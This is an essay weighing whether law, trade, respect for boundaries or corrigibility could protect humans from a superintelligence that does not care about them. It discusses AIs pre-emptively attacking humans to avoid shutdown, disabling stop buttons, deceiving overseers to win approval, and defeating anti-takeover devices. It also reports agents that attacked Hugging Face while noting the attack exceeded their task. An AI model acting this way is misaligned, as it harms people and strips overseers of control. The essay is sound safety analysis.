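A woman taking a night bus home nearly always arrives safely, even though the other passengers care little or nothing about her. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in its *Global Study on Homicide 2023* that 458,000 people died by homicide in 2021, or about one person in 17,000. Partners or relatives killed many of them, so the risk from strangers was even lower. The other passengers leave the woman alone because the police might catch them, they would gain little by hurting her, or they think it would be wrong. If any of these reasons would also restrain a superintelligence, people might be safe around one that didn't care about them.

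### Choosing neighbours by their laws

The economist Robin Hanson gave an early statement of this view in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), which compares choosing robots to choosing a country to move to. Most people would look for a country where they could prosper and where the law kept theft and violence in check, rather than look up how its people answered a survey about values. Hanson thinks people should choose their robots in the same way. While robots are not vastly more capable than humans, both can gain by trading. Later, humans will have few skills to offer and will be like retirees who move abroad and mainly need their neighbours to respect their property. If robots use the same law with humans as they use among themselves, Hanson expects people's savings to buy them a comfortable life in a very rich world, though not a central place in it.

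When some readers asked why the robots wouldn't exterminate everyone, Hanson replied in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* that the rest of society could kill today's retirees and take their savings, but doesn't. Such a plot would be hard to organise, and the retirees would hear about it early and suggest other victims. Anyone who joined in would also have to worry about being next. Hanson had made the same point in 1994 about short people who consider killing all the tall people overnight, since blond people might be next if they succeeded.

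Retirees are a poor test, though, because many people love them. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post responding to Hanson, suggests looking instead at people the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. The post's answer, offered only as a guess, is that the law still gives them some protection.

### How rights are supposed to make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to examine how law might prevent conflict with AIs that don't share human goals. They mainly consider AIs of roughly human ability. Under present law, such an AI belongs to the company that built it. The company would want to replace it with one that served the company's goals better, and the police would side with the company. The AI could therefore expect people to shut it down or reprogram it, which gives it a reason to attack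 first, and people who foresee this have a reason to attack even sooner.

Salib and Goldstein give each outcome a score, with the AI's score first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back.

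Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects the worst, but a law against deleting it might. Salib and Goldstein imagine that people still make the AI work for them, but treat it well enough that obeying is worth 1,500 to it, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People then get 3,500. This peace is fragile, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. If a successful attack brought only 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would not be enough to satisfy both. The AI might also doubt that people would go on honouring a right that required them to give up so much.

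Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue people who damage them or their property. A contract in which both sides promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would survive to enforce it. But a court could enforce a small contract, such as one in which the AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing power. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 trades each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

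This simple model treats later trades as just as valuable as earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including impatience would generally just mean that peace needed more trades, but that is true only if the AI is patient enough. If each trade is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series of trades is worth:

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

This is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the last, trading forever is worth only 3,000, and the AI does better by attacking. The result is the same if each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last. The scores are invented, so the exact threshold means little, but an impatient AI could do better by attacking however many trades it could make.

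The model also requires that nobody knows which trade will be the last. If the AI knew, it would lose no future trade by attacking at that point. People would foresee the attack and strike earlier, the AI would foresee that, and the peace could collapse from the start. An AI building robots to replace its last human workers might know fairly well when it would stop needing people.

Even when trading is worth more than attacking, each side has to trust the other. Suppose that a peaceful future of trade is worth V to the AI, and that the AI thinks people will keep the peace with probability p. If it trades and they attack, it gets nothing. Trading is its better choice only if:

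p × V > 5,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which means p > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

The AI has to be more than 50% confident that people will keep the peace if V is 6,000, but only 10% confident if V is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights by law would help create this confidence, because it would show that people expected to gain from peace.

They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. This is good evidence about groups that can badly hurt each other, but we can't infer much from it about an AI that could easily win a war.

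### When one side can't fight back

Salib and Goldstein also imagine a war that either side is equally likely to win and that destroys 20% of all resources. Each side can expect 40% on average, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave them more than that. More generally, if the AI would win with probability q and the war would destroy a fraction d of all resources, then the most that it would let humans keep for the sake of peace is:

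1 − q(1 − d)

If the AI and humans had even odds of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, humans could keep up to 60% in a deal the AI would prefer to fighting. If the AI had a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%, that share would be about 2%. Even 2% might be plenty, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. But if the AI were certain to win and the war would destroy nothing, the share would fall to zero.

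Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. If an AI could defeat humanity at almost no cost and had nothing to gain from trade, they write, "We are dead either way." They think only an extremely powerful AI could reach that point, and they suggest ways to prevent it. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons and from improving themselves without human oversight. People could build a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to seize power. These measures might work for some time, but a superintelligence would have a strong reason to find and disable the device.

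Thomas Hobbes identified the same limit in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people need a common authority because they are equal enough that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. This gives the strong a reason to accept laws too. But he added that there would be no reason why a man with irresistible power should not rule everyone as he saw fit.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, however badly people treated them. Hume thought humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but people would owe them no justice. The creatures could not own anything, because "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions". He thought humans stand in this position towards animals.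 He also observed that Europeans had imagined themselves in the same position towards American Indians, and had thrown off the restraints of both justice and humanity in their treatment of them.

Humans would be as weak beside a superintelligence as Hume's creatures were beside their masters. Hume thought only compassion and kindness would restrain the masters. If he was right, Hanson's retirees would keep their savings only as long as the robots let them, and law could not replace care.

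David Gauthier reached a similar conclusion in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which tries to derive morality from self-interest. He argued that rational people would accept rules that benefited everyone who followed them. They would keep these rules even when they could gain by cheating, because others cooperate only with people they can trust. An AI might keep its word to partners it needed for the same reason. But Gauthier recognised that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall "beyond the pale" of a morality based on mutual benefit. He also accepted that when one party is much stronger, it may gain most by coercing the other, and that his theory would then give it no reason not to.

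Many philosophers take this as a reason to reject such theories. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know how talented or rich they would be. Somebody who might turn out to be weak would want protection for the weak. If the people choosing also didn't know whether they would be humans or AIs, they would presumably want protection for humans. This idea of justice is more attractive, but it doesn't explain why a superintelligence would act on it. The AI would know that it was the stronger party, so it would follow these principles only if it already wanted to be fair.

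### Treaties that the stronger side broke

In the 1860s, the Lakota and their allies made a chain of American forts so hard to hold that the United States agreed to abandon them. The 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux, the larger group of peoples to which the Lakota belong. It also required three quarters of the adult men to sign any agreement giving up reserved land. Six years later, an army expedition found gold in the hills. In 1877 Congress took them, although only about a tenth of the men had signed. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux compensation, but they have refused the money because they want the land.

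The treaty's terms were the same in 1877 as in 1868, but the land had become more valuable to the Americans. Hunters had also killed most of the bison the Lakota lived on, which made it harder for the Lakota to keep fighting. A superintelligence's promises to humans might fail in the same way as it grew stronger and found new uses for Earth.

In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the Cherokee were still forced off their land.

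Stronger parties sometimes make amends. New Zealand has returned some land and paid compensation to Māori for breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British signed with Māori chiefs in 1840. But it did so partly because Māori protested and voted, and partly because many other New Zealanders had come to think the breaches were wrong. People living under an indifferent AI could not count on similar political influence or moral concern.

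### Would AIs need law among themselves?

A single AI that was stronger than everyone else combined would not need law. Many AIs of similar power might need it to protect themselves from one another, and Hanson's view is most likely to hold in that case. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes law as a promise by a large majority to side with whoever is in danger of being dominated. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit allies who hold most of the power in society before somebody reports the plot. Each recruit also has to worry about being the next target. Neither obstacle depends on empathy, so both might also work among machines. Humans could then be powerless and still be fairly safe, provided that enough different AIs upheld the law. Plotting would be much easier if three AIs held half of all power.

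Matthew Barnett, who warned that AI could drive wages below subsistence, makes a similar case for compromise with AIs whose aims differ from ours. He argues that trying to take over the world is risky for any AI that isn't stronger than all the others combined, and that an AI could get very rich by selling its work. By then, humans would be too weak to threaten it, and it would have no more need to rob them than Jeff Bezos has to rob a minimum-wage worker. Stealing from humans would also weaken the property rights that protected the AI's own wealth. An AI that expected newer models to overtake it might also want to keep rules that protect older ones. Hanson suggests in *Chalmers Reply #2* that older generations could pay younger ones to remain loyal to them. He thinks this would be easier than proving that no AI will ever develop bad values.

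Barnett's critics reply that AIs might obey the law only until they could break it safely, or might together seize what humans own and share it among themselves. Barnett doubts that AIs would unite against humans, because their interests would also differ from each other's. That is plausible, but AIs with different interests could still agree on how to treat humans. In 1884 and 1885, fourteen rival governments met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming the coast of Africa. The rules helped them avoid fighting each other, but no African ruler took part. AIs that needed laws to deal with each other might likewise write laws that gave humans no rights.

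*Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore warns against any obvious dividing line between humans and AIs. If everyone can see the line, potential attackers can expect others on their side to join in. They also have less reason to fear being looted next, because the looting could stop at the line. The post recommends one system of law for everyone and, ideally, so many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures that nobody can tell where the line is. Salib and Goldstein's plan would make the line clearer, because it gives AIs special duties and denies them rights to privacy, reproduction and self-improvement. They have good reasons for these separate rules, since AIs that could copy themselves freely might soon outnumber humans.

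Mixing with the majority doesn't guarantee a minority's safety either. German Jews had worked with, fought beside and married other Germans for generations when the Nazis came to power in 1933. The government used law to separate them from other Germans. The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took away their citizenship, and official rules under those laws set out who counted as Jewish. Later decrees took their property, and then the regime began to murder them.

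A law that AIs wrote for themselves might also overlook things that harm only humans. People ban some kinds of pollution because they have to breathe the air. AIs that could work at 70°C would have no such reason to ban waste heat that would make Earth too hot for people. Humans might be able to ban it while they still had power, but the ban would protect them afterwards only if the AIs left it in place.

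One reader of the essay *The technology of liberalism* argues that what matters is how widely the power to hurt others is spread, and that democracy came about because it is easy to teach a peasant to kill a knight with a gun. This history is too simple, since many armed peasants have lived under kings. Still, the argument explains why humans who owned a lot of property might not be safe if AIs had all the weapons.

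### An AI that never trespasses

In the cases discussed so far, the AI keeps the peace only because it gains from doing so. An AI that respected boundaries would leave people alone even if it gained nothing.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this motive in *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024). Clippy is the nickname of an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith argues that Clippy is at fault for killing people and taking what belongs to them, as well as for its strange taste. He sees AI risk as largely an extreme version of the old problem of keeping a balance of power among people with different values. In a passage that *The technology of liberalism* quotes, he says that power and ethics make boundaries bind in the world Yudkowsky fears, where the AIs have all the power and none of the ethics. An AI that respected boundaries would have some of the ethics, even if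 it still liked only paperclips.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch has tried to define boundaries precisely, in a series of posts that he began in 2022. His examples include a cell's membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a yard and the firewall around a computer network. What these have in common is that the outside affects the inside mainly through the boundary. In simplified form, a perfect boundary satisfies:

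I(inside at the next moment; outside now | inside and boundary now) = 0

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The value is zero for a perfect boundary, because once you know the present state of the inside and the boundary, knowing about the outside doesn't help you predict what happens inside next. Real boundaries leak, as when X-rays pass through someone's skin, so the value is usually above zero.

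An AI could apply a definition like this to many kinds of creatures without first learning what each one wanted. Critch also thinks boundaries can help settle what each side keeps if a negotiation fails. This matters for trade, because the Sylvanian hotdog maker can refuse a bad offer only if she keeps her field. But words reach people through their eyes and ears, which are part of the boundary. By this measure alone, an AI that talked her into selling the field for a worthless promise would not have violated her boundary. The AI would also need rules about deception and consent, which are much harder to define.

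It matters whether the AI treats boundaries as a limit on its own conduct or as something to protect. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished between never violating rights oneself and trying to minimise the total number of violations. An AI with the second aim might lock everybody up to prevent burglary. An AI that only limited its own conduct wouldn't do that, but it might do nothing when another AI attacked people.

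Nor could the AI simply refuse to take any risk of harming people, because nearly everything it did would carry some risk. Suppose that it accepted a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone each time it acted. After a million such actions, the chance that it had killed at least one person would be:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this kind of problem for absolute moral rules in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). The AI could instead limit the total risk it poses to people, but somebody would have to decide how much risk was acceptable for the sake of its other goals, which is close to deciding how much weight to give people's lives.

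Current AI systems can recognise a boundary and still cross it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote that the attack was outside their task, and carried on. Competition might also favour AIs that don't respect boundaries, since they could take resources that more scrupulous AIs left alone.

Even an AI that kept its rules perfectly might let people starve. Suppose it buys farmland from willing sellers at a fair price and covers the fields with solar panels. Food becomes scarce and expensive, and people with no land or savings can no longer afford to eat. Millions die, although the AI has not killed, robbed or deceived anyone. Something similar happened in Bengal in 1943, when perhaps three million people died in a famine. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had only slightly less food than usual that year. Food prices had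 risen much faster than the wages of rural workers, who could no longer buy enough. Some historians think the shortage was worse than Sen believed, but he was right that people can starve while everyone respects property rights.

Stricter boundaries would prevent some of these deaths. The philosopher John Locke held that people may take land if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick kept a version of this condition, under which nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. An AI that followed a similar rule would have to leave people at least as able to feed themselves as they were before it arrived, which would mean protecting the climate and enough farmland. Humanity survived for hundreds of thousands of years without help from a superintelligence, so it could probably survive beside one that kept to this rule. The survival claim would then be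 false, because an AI that didn't care about people would still leave them able to live.

But people would still be on their own in disasters the AI didn't cause. In 1815 the volcano Tambora erupted in what is now Indonesia, and the following summer was so cold that harvests failed across much of Europe and North America. If that happened again, an AI might have warehouses full of food grown on its own land. It would share the food if it cared about people, but if it only respected boundaries, it would have no reason to feed anyone who couldn't pay.

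## Could obedience do the work of care?

If a superintelligence reliably did as people said, they might not need it to care about them. After a failed harvest, they could order it to release food from its warehouses, whether or not it cared if they ate. They could also tell it to stop building on farmland, or they could switch it off.

Hinton thinks a powerful AI would not obey for long. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that any smart AI agent will soon try to stay alive and gain more control. He said the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He therefore argued that developers should give AIs something like maternal instincts. At the conference a year later, shortly after the attack on Hugging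 Face, he repeated that people must make AIs "care about us more than they care about themselves" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

Hinton does not claim to know how to do this. In a talk in Toronto, he called the idea "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*.

### An assistant or a mother?

Hinton's argument depends on three claims: that people will lose control of AIs much smarter than they are, that only the AIs' care could then protect people, and that an AI that cared would keep caring even if it could rewrite itself.

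The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejects the claim about control. In *AI Is a Tool, and Its Values Are Human Values* (Issues in Science and Technology), she says that tools have no independent values. On a panel with Hinton in August 2026, she again called AI a tool and warned against taking away people's agency (Buntz 2026, *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*). But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were doing something nobody at OpenAI wanted, so calling an AI a tool doesn't ensure that it will serve its owner's aims. Li's concern for agency is a good reason to want control of AI, but it isn't evidence that people can keep that control.

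Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, also expects people to stay in charge. In posts that Futurism quotes, he observes that political, business and military leaders often direct people smarter than themselves. This is a fair reply to Hinton's claim that the mother and baby are the only model. But a prime minister can dismiss a brilliant adviser because the guards obey the prime minister. If AIs replaced both the adviser and the guards, the dismissal might be harder. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, asks in NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* how anyone could retain power forever over entities more powerful than humans. Nobody has a convincing answer, though one may exist.

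LeCun wants to build AIs that can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within limits that include subservience to humans and empathy. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* reports that he would add many simple rules, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun describes Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own, but Hinton thinks permanent subservience won't work. LeCun's plan also needs a different kind of AI, because developers train today's language models to follow rules rather than building the rules into their design.

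The mother-and-baby example shows that a helpless creature can be safe with a powerful one that cares, but this is not what people usually mean by control. A crying baby can get its mother out of bed only because she cares. If she is mistaken about what it needs, the baby can't correct her or stop her from giving it the wrong medicine.

Mothers also have an evolutionary history that no AI shares. Babies carry their parents' genes, so natural selection favoured parents who looked after them. LeCun notes that parental drives also extend to helpless or cute animals of other species, even ones people might otherwise eat. This is some evidence that care can reach beyond the offspring it evolved to protect, but many people still eat animals they find cute, such as lambs.

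Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, doubts that a maternal instinct exists. Many women don't bond with their babies immediately, and attachment often develops over time. This is a reason to drop the word "instinct", but it may help Hinton's proposal, because developers can train an AI and cannot give it an evolutionary past. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects that the metaphor treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. Hinton could answer that objection by talking about parents instead of mothers.

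Boran also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. But an AI could value people's well-being for its own sake without hormones, so his argument doesn't rule out care in the sense used here. It leaves open whether an AI's care would last when its incentives changed.

### Would an AI keep its care?

Hinton thinks an AI that cared about people would want to keep caring. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports his reasoning from a talk in Tenerife that October. A mother might wish she could sleep through her baby's crying, but she wouldn't want to lose her instincts, because she knows the baby would suffer. This agrees with Bostrom's point that an agent usually has reason to preserve its final goals. By the same reasoning, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for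 people would preserve that idea too.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested whether care can survive further learning in a tiny simulated world. A "mother" program taught a "child" program to bring water to thirsty people, then left. The child also earned rewards for a task of its own, which Balogh compares to a video game. Suppose that helping is worth h to the child, its own task is worth x, and it pays a penalty k for leaving someone thirsty. It does better by neglecting the person whenever:

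x − k > h

A big enough reward outweighs any penalty. Balogh therefore used a veto, which removes harmful actions from the list before the child compares their rewards. The veto has to cover actions that lead to harm later. If the only water is poisoned and the person must drink within two steps, a child that carries on with its own task harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to replace the water. In one set of trials, programs with a protected veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

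But those programs had no way to remove the veto. Hinton's argument requires that a program would choose to keep it, and Balogh has no general result on whether one would. The experiment shows how designers could protect care from a learner's other goals in a world small enough for them to list everything that matters, but a superintelligence might get past the protection.

### Letting people press the button

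An AI is corrigible if it lets people shut it down, retrain it or change its goals, and doesn't deceive them to prevent this. Corrigibility differs slightly from obedience, because a corrigible AI might refuse to do a job but would not stop its owners from retraining it to comply.

An obedient AI could be safe without valuing anyone's welfare. Suppose an AI whose main goal is to build railways plans a line through a village. It gives no weight to the villagers, but its operators do, and they tell it to stop. If it stops and lets the operators change the route, the villagers keep their homes.

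The AI needs a reason to stop, however, and Omohundro's chess robot had a reason not to let anyone unplug it. Say that the railway AI expects to achieve a value of N by carrying on and S if someone presses its stop button. If N is larger, it has a reason to disable the button. If S is larger, it has a reason to press the button itself, or to frighten somebody into pressing it. Designers could try to make the AI neutral by adding N − S to its score whenever someone presses the button:

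S + (N − S) = N

The AI then expects N either way. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined this solution in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found it was not enough, because an AI that is neutral about the button has no reason to repair it if it breaks, or to put one in the new AIs it builds.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) derives a reason to accept shutdown from care combined with doubt. The robot in their model wants people to get what they want, but it isn't sure what that is. Suppose it thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40% chance of doing them 10 worth of harm. If it acts at once, the plan is worth 2 on average. If it first lets a person who knows the answer switch it off, it avoids the harm and can expect:

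0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore gains by leaving the switch alone. But a robot that was 99% sure of its plan would expect 9.8 by acting at once and 9.9 by waiting. If the person also made the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting would be worth only about 9.4, and the robot would do better by acting at once. A more capable AI would often be surer that it knew what people wanted, so this kind of deference could fade, which would be most dangerous if the AI were wrong.

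### An AI that wants only to be correctable

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a goal that doesn't depend on the AI's doubts. In *Corrigibility as Singular Target* (2024), he argues that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. The AI would try to keep its "principal", a particular person or group, able to find and fix its flaws. It would therefore repair a broken stop button, report its own mistakes, and build stop buttons into any new machines.

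Harms wants this to be the only goal because any other goal could conflict with it. An AI with the added goal of curing cancer would have a reason to resist someone about to close its laboratory. He also thinks corrigibility is a simpler target than all of human values. Developers might not have to hit it exactly at first, he thinks, because a nearly corrigible AI could help people find what was still wrong with it. Christiano made a similar argument in 2017.

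In *AGI Ruin* (2022), two years before Harms's proposal, Yudkowsky objected that corrigibility conflicts with intermediate aims of the kind Bostrom lists. Harms can reply that these aims are only means to a final goal, and that an AI whose final goal is to remain correctable would defeat that goal by making itself hard to correct. This seems right for an AI that has exactly that goal.

Training an AI to obey might give it a slightly different goal, such as getting its principal to approve of its work. While the AI is weak, it would earn approval by being honest and accepting correction, so it would look just like a corrigible AI. Once it can predict which words will win approval, it can say them whether or not they are true, and the principal may never see anything to correct.

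Greater capability could also make an AI harder to correct, even if it sincerely wanted correction. People can fix only the flaws they notice, and Hinton warned in Tenerife that AIs may move to more efficient languages that humans can't understand. If an AI honestly presented a plan with a million steps, its principal could do little except trust it. If the AI summarized the plan and knew how each possible summary would affect the principal's decision, it could hardly avoid steering that decision through its choice of summary. Harms says his proposal is a less dangerous way to build powerful AI, but he doesn't claim it is safe.

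### Why some developers want both

Zhao (2025) reports that Hinton expects technology companies to resist his idea because they assume that humans must stay in control. Anthropic wants AI to care about people and also to remain under human control. It considers training an AI only to conform to outside instructions in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Such an AI might refuse to help make a biological weapon because the rules forbade it, without caring about the victims. If it ever rejected the rules, it would have no other reason to refuse. Anthropic is also wary of an AI that simply acts on its own judgement, because training may have given the AI mistaken values that nobody has noticed.

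It therefore tries to give Claude good values, while asking it to put an even higher priority on not undermining human oversight. Anthropic describes each as insurance against the failure of the other. If the training in values goes wrong, people can still correct Claude. If the training in accepting oversight goes wrong, Claude may still treat people well. There are four possible results:

| | Accepts correction | Resists correction |
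|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose a little when they correct it wrongly | People may do well, but only because its values happen to be good |
| Flawed values | People can fix the flaws they find | People may be unable to stop it |

Suppose each kind of training fails 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, both kinds would fail together only 1% of the time. The failures are probably not independent, because the same company uses similar methods for both. If half of the failures in one were also failures in the other, both would fail together 5% of the time. Using both kinds of training would still be worthwhile as insurance, but it would provide much less protection than if the failures were independent.

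Harms's worry about mixed goals also applies here, since an AI that cares about people has a reason to resist a correction that would hurt them. Anthropic responds by limiting how Claude may resist. Claude can argue, and it can refuse to take part in something it considers seriously wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work, escape, or fight shutdown and retraining. Anthropic does not want this restraint to depend on Claude's other values. It accepts that Claude would hold back even when resisting would be right, because people can't yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to make exceptions.

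OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks them in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's rules first, then instructions from developers who build on its models, then those from users. Under a 2025 revision, a model should not adopt goals beyond what these instructions and the Model Spec imply. OpenAI rules out goals such as self-preservation, avoiding shutdown and enforcing law or morality. An OpenAI model should still refuse to help with a biological weapon, but its reason should be that a rule no user can override forbids it.

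The two approaches differ most when no rule covers the situation. Anthropic hopes that Claude's concern for people will guide it, while OpenAI wants its models to work out what the people giving the instructions would have intended. Inferring that intent can prevent some disasters even if the AI doesn't care about people. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide. He says a moderately intelligent AI might decide to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that the purpose was to give people a better world. Both companies' documents describe how they want their models to behave, but agents built on both companies' models broke their limits in July 2026.

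### One reservoir and two governors

Understanding what a commander intends protects people only if the commander intends them no harm. A perfectly obedient AI might run a province's reservoir during a drought. It can release 100 million litres a day. Households need 60 million, and herders downstream, across the border, depend on another 10 million. A cotton estate will buy as much water as it can get.

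The governor wants people to have enough to drink. She orders the AI to supply every household first and sell the rest, so it sends 60 million litres to the households and 40 million to the estate. It also finds leaks that her engineers had missed for years. But she has forgotten the herders, and the AI gives them no weight. Their wells start to dry up. When somebody finally tells her, she changes the order, and by that afternoon the AI is releasing 10 million litres to them and selling 30 million to the estate.

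Her successor owns shares in the estate and doesn't care who goes thirsty. He orders the AI to sell the water to whoever pays most. The estate buys 85 million litres, and the richest households buy the other 15 million. The AI carries out this order as skilfully as it carried out hers. If he asks it to predict where protests will start and close the roads there first, it does that too. Under both governors, its goal is to do what the governor wants.

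An AI that cared about people might have told the first governor about the herders before their wells ran dry. It might also have refused to serve the second, as human officials sometimes do. In Manila in February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos's commanders sent marines in tanks against rebel soldiers. The marines refused to drive through the crowd protecting the rebels, and Marcos fled the country two days later. Obedient AIs in the marines' place would have driven on. Anthropic wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a leader needs to seize power, and to refuse to help.

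In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people, and it had also tried to make biological weapons. It failed to kill far more people partly because its members lacked the skill. An obedient superintelligence would supply that skill to anyone who could command it. Few rulers want everyone dead, since they need people to rule, but humanity's survival could depend on keeping people like Aum's members from commanding such a system.

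An AI's refusal to carry out a harmful order would not be enough to protect people if its commander could retrain it. Anthropic writes that if someone stole Claude, or if Anthropic committed extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping but should still not resist shutdown or retraining. The second governor could therefore order his engineers to remove a corrigible AI's concern for thirsty people, and the AI would not resist.

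## What separates a future humans merely survive from a good one?

Suppose Clippy, the AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, leaves humans the solar system because somebody pays it to, and the payments never stop. A hundred billion healthy, happy people live there and govern themselves for as long as the Sun shines. Clippy turns everything else within its reach into paperclips.

A future in which people live much better than they do now, but only in one star system, is very good on a human scale. One can also judge it on a cosmic scale, by comparing everything in it, for all beings, with the best that could have happened. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If each of them could have supported lives as good as these, this future contains only one part in 10²² of the good that was possible.

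The low score depends on the assumption that good lives add up, so that two happy solar systems are twice as good as one. Someone who thinks a future with a hundred billion happy people is close to the best possible would rate this one highly on both scales.

A future can also go badly on the human scale but well on the cosmic one. Humans might die out and leave behind AIs with wonderful lives, if AIs can have lives that go well. People disagree about how bad that would be. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, describes a "humanity forever" view, whose supporters would find a future run by AIs empty of what people care about, even if the AIs thought hard about morality. Others think a great future would have to be radically different from humanity today, perhaps with other beings in charge.

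### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Writers on AI risk often use words that seem to be about human lives when they are thinking on a cosmic scale. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures with plenty of living people. The loss of potential must be permanent, so Bostrom says that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years would be horrible but would not qualify, since humanity could recover.

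In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) distinguishes three kinds of existential catastrophe. Humans could go extinct, or they could survive while civilisation either collapses and never recovers or continues in a terrible form that it can never escape. All three involve "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", the general definition that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes from Ord's book.

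In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe a superintelligence that takes power from humans and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves humans as people have conserved giant pandas. They count this as an existential catastrophe. Clippy's solar system would also count under Bostrom's definition, because nearly all of humanity's potential is gone. The people there could still live long and happy lives without noticing anything wrong.

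Human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom defines such a catastrophe in terms of intelligent life that began on Earth, which could include AIs, and Ord says that by "humanity" he doesn't mean to exclude the successors of *Homo sapiens*.

It isn't always obvious when humanity's potential is gone. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define a catastrophe by lost potential or by lost expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose an AI confines everybody to Earth and there is a 5% chance that it will ever let them out. Humanity still has its potential, in the sense that it could still do great things. But if a confined humanity can achieve very little, about 95% of the expected value is already gone. Expected value seems the better measure here, since most prisoners with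 a 5% chance of parole would say they had lost something.

### Surviving times Flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill has turned the cosmic scale into a simple model. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, multiplies the chance of avoiding a catastrophe this century, which he calls Surviving, by the value of the future if we do avoid one, which he calls Flourishing:

expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

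He measures Flourishing as a percentage of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. To illustrate, he supposes that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, which is close to what he believes:

0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08

Removing every risk to survival would give 1.00 × 0.10 = 0.10. Keeping survival at 80% and raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would give the same result, because 0.80 × 0.125 is also 0.10.

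Removing all the risk therefore gains 2 percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 100% would gain 72, which is 36 times as much. For any chance of survival S and any value F, the ratio between these two gains is:

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S)

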